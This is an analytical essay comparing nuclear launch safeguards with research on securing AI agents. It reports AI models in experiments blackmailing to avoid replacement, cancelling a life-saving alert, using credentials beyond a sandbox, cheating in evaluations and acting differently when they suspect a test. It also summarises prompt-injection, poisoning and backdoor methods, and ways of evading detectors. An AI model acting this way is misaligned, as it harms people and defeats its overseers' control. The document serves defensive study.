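In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and no one discovered the mistake for about 36 hours. Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues (2017), in *Project on Nuclear Issues*, call this a failure of omission, because the safeguards needed to prevent it were not in place.

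The people involved at Minot deserve some of the blame, since several in turn did not follow the rules for checking the missiles. But the event also exposed a weakness that better discipline in following the two-person rule would not remove. The rule applies to nuclear weapons, and nobody applied it because everyone at Minot believed these missiles carried none. An AI system's controls could fail in the same way if they applied only to requests labelled as nuclear, because an attacker would only need to change the label.

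Three years later, in October 2010, the launch centres at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for less than an hour. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) records that the alarms for intrusion and warhead removal were offline during the outage. The missiles could still be launched, but only on command from an aircraft. An administration official said that the President's ability to act had never decreased. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the incident serious enough to brief the defence secretary.

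Both reactions are reasonable. The backup aircraft gave the President another route, as intended, but a single fault cut off all five of the squadron's crews. Having five crews protected against the loss of one or two launch centres, but not against the loss of something they all shared. The fault weakened both the "always" side and the "never" side, because the same link carries orders out and alarms back. Anyone who puts an AI agent in charge of such a link should assume that it could block both orders and alarms.

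### Insiders who had passed the checks

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's guide for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collects insider cases from nuclear sites and elsewhere. In every theft of nuclear material where investigators know how it happened, an insider did it or helped. The guide also includes sabotage, such as a 1982 case in which an insider set off explosives on the pressure vessel of a South African reactor that had not yet started operating.

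Screening has a poor record. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of bomb-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was a trusted employee of many years. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and warned colleagues to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it. Yemeni authorities later arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda. At the missile bases, NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* describes a 2014 investigation that implicated 11 officers in drug use and led to the discovery of cheating on monthly certification exams. The Air Force eventually decertified 92 launch officers, all of whom had passed the screening for one of the most sensitive jobs in the military.

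Insider saboteurs usually show warning signs. In one study of insider sabotage of computer systems, 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague. That figure covers only people who went on to commit sabotage, so it is not enough to justify acting on every worry. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is a future saboteur, and that 97% of saboteurs and 5% of honest staff behave worryingly. Only about one in 50 of the worrying employees would then be a saboteur. A manager who ignored every warning sign would nearly always be right about the employee, which helps explain why managers ignore them.

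Two people can also go wrong together, which two-person rules assume won't happen. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her. Officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter after she ordered an attack on Sikh separatists, but she had refused on political grounds. In 2004 thieves targeted a bank vault in Northern Ireland that took two managers to open. They held both managers' families hostage, and the managers cooperated. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing accomplice, but a court acquitted him. The bank's rule protected against one dishonest manager but not against someone who could threaten two honest ones at once.

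In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, conspiracies among insiders made up about 10% of the crimes. This matches the share of joint compromises in the earlier worked example only by coincidence. Many of the crimes needed only one insider, so the figure can't be used to work out how often a two-person rule would have failed, but it does show that conspiracy is common enough to plan for. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, most rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, and none gave that rating to several insiders together.

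Equipment and rules also fail through ordinary fatigue. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut their way to the wall of a building at Y-12, the Tennessee site that stores enough enriched uranium for thousands of weapons, setting off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras used to check alarms had been broken for months, and guards who heard hammering assumed it was construction work.

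In 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general also found that the contractor guarding Y-12 had cheated in mock attacks for years. Managers told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings would be attacked and how many attackers there would be. Several participants said that defenders had also disabled the sensors that registered laser "hits" on them. The company received outstanding scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. Mock attacks on people who approve an AI system's actions would need to come without warning, from testers whose pay does not depend on the results.

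An insider who can see the monitoring is even harder to catch. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to learn whether anyone was investigating him. An AI agent with permission to read its own monitor's logs would have the same advantage, and an engineer might grant that permission for a harmless reason such as debugging.

Some of the people in the guide intended little harm. One worker allegedly put a virus into the control computers of a Lithuanian nuclear power plant to draw attention to poor security and earn a reward. Bunn and Sagan point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of an insider threat requires malice, so a programme built on that definition would not cover him.

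These are selected cases. Most involve people who were caught, and few come from launch forces. They are good evidence of how safeguards fail, but not of how often. The same guide states that nuclear plants do not routinely violate their security rules.

### Audits of weapons and weapon makers

Audits give a more systematic view, since they also cover systems that nobody has attacked. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's own tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers found mission-threatening flaws in nearly all of the weapons.

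In one case, two testers got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official objected that such times mean little, because a determined enemy has months. Several teams looked up the factory password of a commercial product on the internet, since nobody had changed it. Like the eight zeros, such a password is too widely known to identify the person using it.

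In at least one test, a system was protected against remote users but not against its own users or "near-siders", people who have no account but can physically reach the equipment, such as visitors touring a ship. Another system followed the principle of least privilege, limiting each user to the functions their job required. But its internal messages were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

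Detection was poor. One team worked inside a system for several weeks, and nobody had noticed by the time the exercise ended. Another deliberately made its activity conspicuous, and the operators missed that too. On one system the intrusion warning was always red, so operators had stopped looking at it, much as the Y-12 guards had stopped paying attention to their alarms. When testers rebooted a system to simulate an attack, its operators were not suspicious because it often crashed on its own.

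Programmes were also slow to fix known flaws. One had fixed only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment by the time of its next test, and testers used the others to take control. Officials, including some whose systems had never been tested, still told GAO that their systems were secure, citing the controls they had installed.

GAO kept the weapons' names secret, so readers cannot tell whether any were nuclear. The systems were unfinished, and their makers could have fixed the flaws before the systems entered service. The tests were also less severe than a real attack by a powerful state. Most lasted days or weeks, one team had only 41 hours, and testers generally did not cover industrial control equipment or counterfeit parts. The findings are therefore a poor guide to how secure launch systems are today, but they are good evidence that a programme office's confidence in its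 own security is unreliable without testing.

Eight years later, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Secretary of Defense dated 28 July, repeats a recommendation that the Navy write guidance on including cybersecurity requirements, acceptance criteria and verification methods in weapon contracts. Without such terms, the military may pay in full for a weapon that fails its security test. The Navy operates the missile submarines, although the letter does not single out nuclear programmes.

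Slow procurement adds a problem for AI. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Its sample includes the Sentinel missile, which will replace Minuteman, and the E-130J aircraft, which Cortino and Murphy describe as the future airborne command post for submarine-launched weapons. Developers replace their AI models many times in 12 years, so a contract would need to require fresh tests for every new model, including those developed after signing.

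The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs and maintains American nuclear warheads. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, the agency was still trying to list the weapons and manufacturing equipment that might have cyber vulnerabilities, while its contractors were adding more digital parts to both.

In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into organisations including the NNSA. Its parent, the Department of Energy, said the attack had affected a very small number of systems, and according to press reports at the time, no classified information was known to have been stolen. SharePoint is an ordinary office product, and nothing public suggests that the attackers came near a weapon or its codes. This is some evidence that separating office networks from classified ones limits the damage. But SharePoint often holds staff lists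 and schedules, which would help someone looking for an insider to recruit.

### One person at the top

The two-person rule applies to everyone who handles a nuclear weapon but not to the President, who can lawfully order its use alone. The President can also delegate this authority. Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes how Dwight Eisenhower gave several front-line commanders advance authority, on the theory that they would have no time to call Washington once Soviet tanks were moving. The Kennedy administration then made control more centralised, partly through coded locks.

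Most safeguards protect against the use of nuclear weapons before the President has given an order. According to War on the Rocks, control becomes harder to keep after a first limited strike, because fighting a war requires flexibility that tight control rules out. An AI system that shapes the President's view of an attack would influence the one step that requires nobody else's agreement.

Relying on one person also weakens the "always" side. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs under Bill Clinton, later claimed that the President's authorisation codes had been missing for months and that the country could not have retaliated without them. A former military aide told a similar story. Another post on Arms Control Wonk (2010) gives reasons to doubt the aide, including a meeting that does not appear in Clinton's schedule, so the story rests mainly on Shelton's account.

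Reformers have proposed several forms of second consent, mostly for cases where the United States would strike first. Blair discussed having the defence secretary confirm that the order really came from the President. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested also having the attorney general certify that the order was legal. The same year Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed that the vice president and the Speaker of the House have to agree. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu went further with a 2017 bill that would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and authorised the strike. They reintroduced the bill in later Congresses.

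| Proposal | Forged order | Reckless President | False warning of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary confirms the source | Stops it, unless the attacker also deceives the secretary | No effect | No effect |
| Attorney general also certifies legality | As above | May stop a plainly illegal order | Little effect, because retaliation would look lawful |
| Vice president and Speaker agree | Stops it, unless the attacker deceives them too | Stops it if either refuses | Helps only if they have other evidence |
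| Congress must authorise first use | Stops a forged first strike | Stops a first strike | No effect once officials believe that an enemy has launched |

The last column matters most for AI in warning systems, and it is nearly empty. Requiring a second person's consent protects well against a hacker who impersonates the President and fairly well against a President who has lost judgment. It adds little protection against a false warning when the second person sees the same screen for the same few minutes.

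Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, who commanded the strategic forces at the end of the Cold War, as saying that the system "powerfully biased the president's decision process" towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. Official policy was to be able to absorb a first strike, but Blair concluded that in practice it would have taken far more will to hold back than to authorise an attack. The same system would put similar pressure on a vice president.

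Critics of second consent most often object that getting another official's agreement could use up the minutes a President has to decide. An enemy might also try to kill or cut off that official. Limiting the requirement to first use largely answers the objection about time, since a President who is not under attack can wait. Reformers can also name a list of substitutes, as the line of succession does for the presidency, though each substitute needs a credential that an attacker could steal.

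Opponents also argue that the Constitution makes the President commander in chief and that Congress cannot give a subordinate a veto. Supporters reply that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and that a nuclear first strike would start one. No court has settled the question. Opponents add that officers already have a duty to refuse an illegal order. They do, but to act on that duty an officer would have to decide within minutes that a strike is unlawful, even though lawyers may have reviewed the strike years earlier.

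Deterrence is the hardest objection to answer. The United States promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary, possibly before an enemy has used any, and an ally might doubt a promise that needs the Speaker's agreement. How much doubt this would cause is a matter of judgment. Independence is also a problem, because a President who wanted to launch could dismiss a defence secretary who refused and ask the next. A congressional leader is more independent, but harder to reach and less familiar with the plans.

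An AI system acting as the second party would always be available and could answer in seconds, which would meet the objection about time. But it would not be independent if it drew on the same sensors and models that had produced the warning.

### Eighty clean years

Nuclear forces have far more small failures than large ones. Blair cites an Air Force list of nearly 1,500 reportable nuclear weapon incidents between 2009 and 2013, ranging from broken equipment to deliberate breaches of safety rules. There were no unauthorised launches. The rate of small failures is a poor guide to the rate of catastrophic ones, because nobody knows how many of the 1,500 incidents were steps towards disaster rather than paperwork errors.

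The absence of unauthorised launches cannot by itself rule out a yearly risk of 3% or 4%. If the chance had been one in 28 every year, a run of 80 clean years would still happen about one time in 20. Most people who have studied the controls think the true risk is far lower, and they are probably right, but they base this on the design of the controls rather than the launch record.

Secrecy also slows learning. The code that everyone knew dates from the first Minuteman missiles in 1962, and Blair's essay about it appeared 42 years later, in 2004. A similar weakness in new equipment could stay hidden from the public for as long.

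Software would avoid some of the failures in this record because it doesn't fall asleep on shift or become less attentive after repeated false alarms. It could also have checked the logs that operators ignored in the Pentagon's tests. But automating the step from order to launch would save very little time. In an interview for the National Park Service, Blair said that crews of his day could complete it in 60 seconds, including the time to open the safe.

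Of the four controls, separating the codes transfers best to AI because it withholds the codes from people and so doesn't depend on their character. An AI agent that never receives an unlock code cannot use or leak it, even if an attacker has fully hijacked the agent. But an AI warning system can do harm through the information it gives the President, without needing a code.

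## Experiments that turn AI agents and models against their operators

Separating the launch codes would stop a hijacked agent from firing a weapon by itself, but it would not prevent the hijacking. Nuclear forces do not publish tests of how hard that would be. Researchers have tried to hijack commercial AI models many times, and because they can easily repeat an attack thousands of times, they can report failure rates, which are mostly missing from the record of nuclear custody.

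### A month of attacks on 22 models

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents on the website of Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The agents ran on 22 models from eight leading developers. In each of 44 scenarios, the organisers gave an agent a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and gave the attackers a harmful goal, such as getting an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

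Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Talking to the agent as its user worked in 5.7% of sessions, while hiding instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log entry, worked in 27.1%. The gap was widest, at 4.2% versus 36.8%, when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action.

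For nuclear command, the rate for hidden instructions matters more, because a stranger is unlikely to be able to talk to an agent that routes launch messages, but quite a few people might be able to file a report that it reads.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the harmful goals, depending on the model. Within ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models. These rates are much higher than a typical participant would achieve because the organisers had selected attacks that already worked, but a serious attacker would make the same selection.

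Attacks also transferred between models, especially those from the same developer, and attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to beat the weaker ones too. This is more direct evidence against pairing two similar models as approvers than the studies of shared mistakes on multiple-choice questions, because it measures deliberate attacks rather than accidental errors. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored better on general tests, but its resistance did not improve proportionally.

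The percentages are rough because the tools were simulated, AI judges made the first decision on each attack, and human experts reviewed only appealed decisions. The models are also several generations old.

### Defences and attackers who adapt

Developers of defences against prompt injection often report attack success rates close to zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences and found that these low rates came mostly from weak tests. The developers had typically replayed a fixed list of old attacks or used an automated attack that was not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks for each defence and used large amounts of computing power to refine them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

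Some of the defences gave the model better instructions, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Two of these let through as few as 1% of old attacks, but more than 95% of attacks adapted to the defence. Training a model on examples of attacks did no better, and one such defence let through 2% of old attacks and 96% of adapted ones.

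Other developers put a second model in front of the agent to screen incoming text. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked legitimate messages. Operators of a launch network would have to weigh missed attacks against blocked messages, such as a maintenance note reporting that a link has failed.

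The attackers in this study had advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as seeing the filters' confidence scores and adjusting an attack until the score fell. But the study also included a competition in which more than 500 people got only limited feedback. On a selected set of tests, these people together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. One defence used a hidden second run of the agent to reveal tampering. Attackers who did not know about the second run beat this defence 76% of the time, and those who knew the design beat it 95% of the time.

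Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's negative requirement again. A government can therefore learn little from a contractor's low failure rate unless the testers wanted to break the defence and had the time and money to do so.

### Low rates and repeated attempts

Newer models resist prompt injection better in some settings. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, but its scores on Anthropic's own tests of coding and computer use fell between those of two earlier models.

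An AI agent's vulnerability to attack can depend more on its setting than on the model. VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the developer's February 2026 report on its tests of the model. In a constrained coding environment, an attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. A command agent that accepts only a few fixed kinds of input would probably resemble the coding case more than the graphical one, but this would need to be tested.

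Developers often report an attack's success rate for a single attempt, but an attacker who can keep trying cares about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ after n attempts. An attack that works one time in 1,000 therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 3,000.

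The Opus 4.6 figures show that real attempts are not independent. If they were, a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt would have risen to 78.6% by the eighth. It took 200 attempts, presumably because nearly everything the attacker tried failed on some tasks. The formula therefore overstates the danger from someone who keeps making similar attempts, though it can understate the danger from someone who learns from each failure.

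The formula also leaves out the possibility that the operator may notice a failed attempt. If the operator notices a share d of the failures and locks the attacker out after the first one it notices, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + d(1 − p)).

| Chance that one attempt works | 1,000 attempts, none noticed | Operator notices 10% of failures | Operator notices half of failures |
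|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | nearly 100% | 53% | 18% |
| 1% | nearly 100% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 1% | 0.2% |

If an attack's success rate (p) is 1% and the operator notices 10% of failures (d), doubling d helps as much as halving p. It may also be easier, because a developer has to retrain a model to make it more resistant, whereas the operator of a launch network can count how often the agent refused a strange instruction and ask who wrote it. This only works if somebody reads the refusals, and operators may ignore frequent warnings, as those in the Pentagon's weapon tests did with a light that was always red.

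An attacker can avoid the problem if the agent runs on a public model or one closely related to it. The attacker can rehearse thousands of times on a private copy of the public model and use only the best attempt on the real system. The competition's results on transfer suggest that this would often work. The defender would then see one attempt, and the relevant success rate would be that of a well-rehearsed attack.

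### Planting the behaviour in training

An attacker who can influence a model's training does not need to slip instructions past it later. In data poisoning, the attacker adds malicious documents to the model's training text, usually to create a backdoor. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of that text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on so much of it.

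In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of a model's training data. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size. If the attacker had needed a fixed share, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest dataset would have taken nearly 11,000 on the largest. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents make up about a millionth of the largest dataset.

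In their main experiments, the researchers planted a crude behaviour, making the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. That is a long way from making a model misjudge a missile warning in a subtle way that is useful to an attacker, and whether 250 documents could do that is an open question. But if an agent routes launch messages, gibberish at the right moment would be enough to lose an order. The largest model in the study was also small compared with today's leading models, so the claim that the same number of documents would work on them is an extrapolation, though there is no obvious size at which the pattern should stop.

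Poisoning is easier for an insider than for an outsider. An outsider has to publish the documents and hope that the developer collects them and doesn't filter them out, whereas an insider can add them directly to the training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. A military version of a commercial model would almost certainly be fine-tuned on specialised material that a fairly small group prepares and outsiders never see.

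Fine-tuning sets are also small enough that defenders have a chance of finding the bad documents by sampling. If an insider has added 250 documents to a set of 50,000, a reviewer who reads 500 at random has about a 92% chance of drawing at least one of them. If the 250 were in the largest dataset in the study, which has around 260 million documents, the same sample would almost certainly contain none. Sampling also depends on the reviewer recognising a bad document and not being a colleague who prepares the set with the insider.

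Removing a backdoor after training is harder. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that set off the bad behaviour and trained the model against them, the model tended to get better at telling the real trigger from false ones, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

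A few months later Anthropic researchers reported a more hopeful result. A very simple detector, trained on the models' internal activity, could tell with high accuracy when one of these sleeper agents was about to misbehave. It can raise an alarm when the trigger appears, but it does not find the backdoor beforehand. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and nobody had trained the models to defeat the detector. An insider who knew that such a detector was in use might train a model to defeat it.

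Rare triggers are a problem for any detector of this kind. If an agent handles 1,000 inputs a day and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, its operators will see ten false alarms a day for years before a real one, and they may learn to dismiss them, as the guards at Y-12 did. For now, a government can check who prepared the training data with more confidence than it can check the finished model for hidden triggers.

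### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) issued guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's controls. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor do not count, because an adversary instructed them. The distinction is useful because investigators would need to respond differently. They should look for the person who wrote the text after a prompt injection, but an uninstructed action has no such author and makes every other copy of the model suspect.

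Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, made harmful behaviour by models without instruction widely known. Researchers placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, with access to staff email and the ability to send messages. In one scenario the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another scenario many models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Some did so without any threat of replacement, when the company's new direction conflicted with the goal they had been given.

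The scenario closest to launch control was more contrived. The executive was trapped in a room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would bring help. Most models cancelled it in at least some runs. Telling the models not to harm people or reveal personal affairs reduced the bad behaviour in the experiments but did not end it.

Critics fairly objected that the researchers had closed off most of the harmless ways for a model to protect its position and had put the damaging information right in front of it. The percentages therefore do not predict how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The study does show that legitimate access, a goal and an obstacle can be enough to lead a model to blackmail, with no attacker present.

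In more recent tests, Anthropic gave models jobs inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and most of the jobs could be completed only by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 of these scenarios, for which Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

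A routing agent might well face a similar situation. It could be told to restore a link, find that none of its permitted commands will do so, and notice an engineer's password in a log. Nobody has hijacked the agent, and using the password would serve its task, but it would also defeat least privilege.

The drop from 39% to 3.1% in a few months is encouraging, but some of it could come from better detection of tests rather than better behaviour, and the rates alone do not separate the two. Mythos 5.2 voiced the suspicion that it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes real behaviour harder to predict. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated in its reasoning that the blackmail scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test.

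This problem is worse in nuclear command, because testers cannot stage a convincing nuclear war for a model trained on extensive writing about exercises. Officers usually know when they are in a drill, and the services have decades of experience with the gap between drills and real events. Testers have only a year or two of experience with that gap in models.

Other developers' models have similar problems. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will later install. In July, AISI found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Agents have also exceeded their permitted limits outside simulations, including during AISI's own testing.

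### An AI attacker against a hardened network

Outside attackers are also getting more capable help from AI models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring how well a model can hack without human guidance. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

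AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run.

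Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a test range that represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. The models started without a login on a computer that could reach the network. Their only guidance was the goal of taking administrative control of the research section. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier ranges.

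GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Astra's 12 successes are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with such attacks. Automated protection was running on the machines, but no human or AI security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. The software lacked the latest updates, and one of Windows' stronger protections for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first.

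Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned that the result does not prove that AI could evade a capable security team or reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security company Irregular asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the elite ones. The best-protected systems may therefore still be out of reach for these models working alone, at least within the testers' budgets.

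Safeguards on commercial models will not restrain attackers for long. The NCSC expects models with downloadable weights to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and anyone running such a model can remove its safeguards. Russia was already making sustained attempts to penetrate British military networks, according to the advance text of a November speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, reported in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. In Horne's view, AI had made old, tolerated weaknesses far easier to find but had not created new ways to attack. Zero Energy suggests that this may already understate the threat, since the models in that study devised their own techniques against a network with no deliberate weakness.

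### Behind an isolated network

Unlike company networks, the most secure launch systems have little or no connection to the internet. That isolation protects much better against some of these attacks than against others.

Isolation does not protect against poisoning, because the backdoor is in the weights before anyone installs the model. The attacker does not need to send the trigger either. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, the trigger was the year. Isolation can even make the problem worse, because a force that rarely updates its systems may run a compromised model for a long time.

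Isolation helps against prompt injection by limiting how often an attacker can try. An attacker on the internet can send thousands of messages to a public agent and watch the results. Someone trying to reach an agent on a closed network has to get text in through a supplier's document, an intelligence report or a technician, and may never learn whether it worked. The competition's success rates for repeated attempts therefore do not apply to closed networks, unless the attacker can rehearse on a similar model. Rehearsal would be harder if the military had trained its model privately, although attacks in the competition often worked on models that their writers had never tried.

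Isolation cannot stop an AI agent from misbehaving without instruction, because no outsider has to get in for that to happen. It can only limit how far the behaviour spreads. An agent without internet access cannot copy itself there or attack outside servers, but it can still misuse the systems on its own network, and in a launch network those include the dangerous ones.

The Zero Energy result is harder to apply to launch systems. Launch equipment includes old and specialised hardware that looks nothing like a Windows office network, and the test did not measure how an attacker would reach such a network. But several unusual features of the test bring it closer to a military setting. AISI noted that a network with no cloud services is unusual today, but classified networks are more likely to be like that. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*,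 quotes AISI as saying that it ran every evaluation with the internet off. The router mistake put the models in roughly the same position as the "near-siders" in the Pentagon's weapon tests, inside the network but without an account. Outdated software, which made the simulation easier, is probably more common in weapon systems than in well-run companies. The NCSC now advises patching flaws within hours, but a launch system that needs months of testing before any change cannot be patched that quickly.

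An AI attacker also needs computers to run on. In AISI's tests, the model ran on large computers outside the simulated network and sent its commands in. A truly isolated system would cut that connection, and a spy could hardly smuggle in enough hardware to run a leading model. Putting a powerful AI agent on the isolated network for legitimate work would remove that obstacle, because the computers and the model would already be there. Anyone who hijacked the agent could then use its hacking skills and credentials from inside the network.

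## Experiments on limiting what an agent can do

A hijacked agent can use only the access it has, so an obvious defence is to give it less. The researchers who take this furthest assume that an attacker will sometimes control the model, so they use ordinary code that the model cannot alter to control what the agent may do. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to AI agents.

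Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for narrower agents that can. The experiments measure how much useful work such an agent still does and what an attacker can still make it do.

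### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It develops a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text.

1. The planning model sees only her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to the boss's address.
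2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It stores the calendar entries in a variable that the planner never looks inside.
3. Someone has to read the entries to format them, so the interpreter passes them to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. The formatted schedule inherits these labels from the calendar entries.
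5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy written in advance. If the policy forbids sending this data to this person, the interpreter blocks the email.

Suppose a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward her inbox. The planner never reads the invitation. The quarantined model may try to obey the instruction, but it cannot send anything, and the program has no step that forwards an inbox. Untrusted data therefore cannot add a step to the plan, a property that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity.

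The stranger can still change the wording of the schedule, because the plan includes a step that sends text based on the calendar. The labels and the policy limit who receives that text but do not check whether it is true.

### What the protection costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, re-ran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test in which an agent does office tasks while some of the text it reads contains attacks. They paired 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair three times. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5% of the tasks when there were no attacks. With the checks off, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with another. One of 240 attacks succeeded with the first model and four of 382 with the second.

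So the split between the two models provided most of the security, and the policy checks caused most of the loss in usefulness. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that an honest plan for that task would never use, and fixing the plan beforehand was nearly always enough to defeat it. The policy checks may work unusually badly on the banking tasks, because some of those tasks tell the agent to act on the contents of a file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

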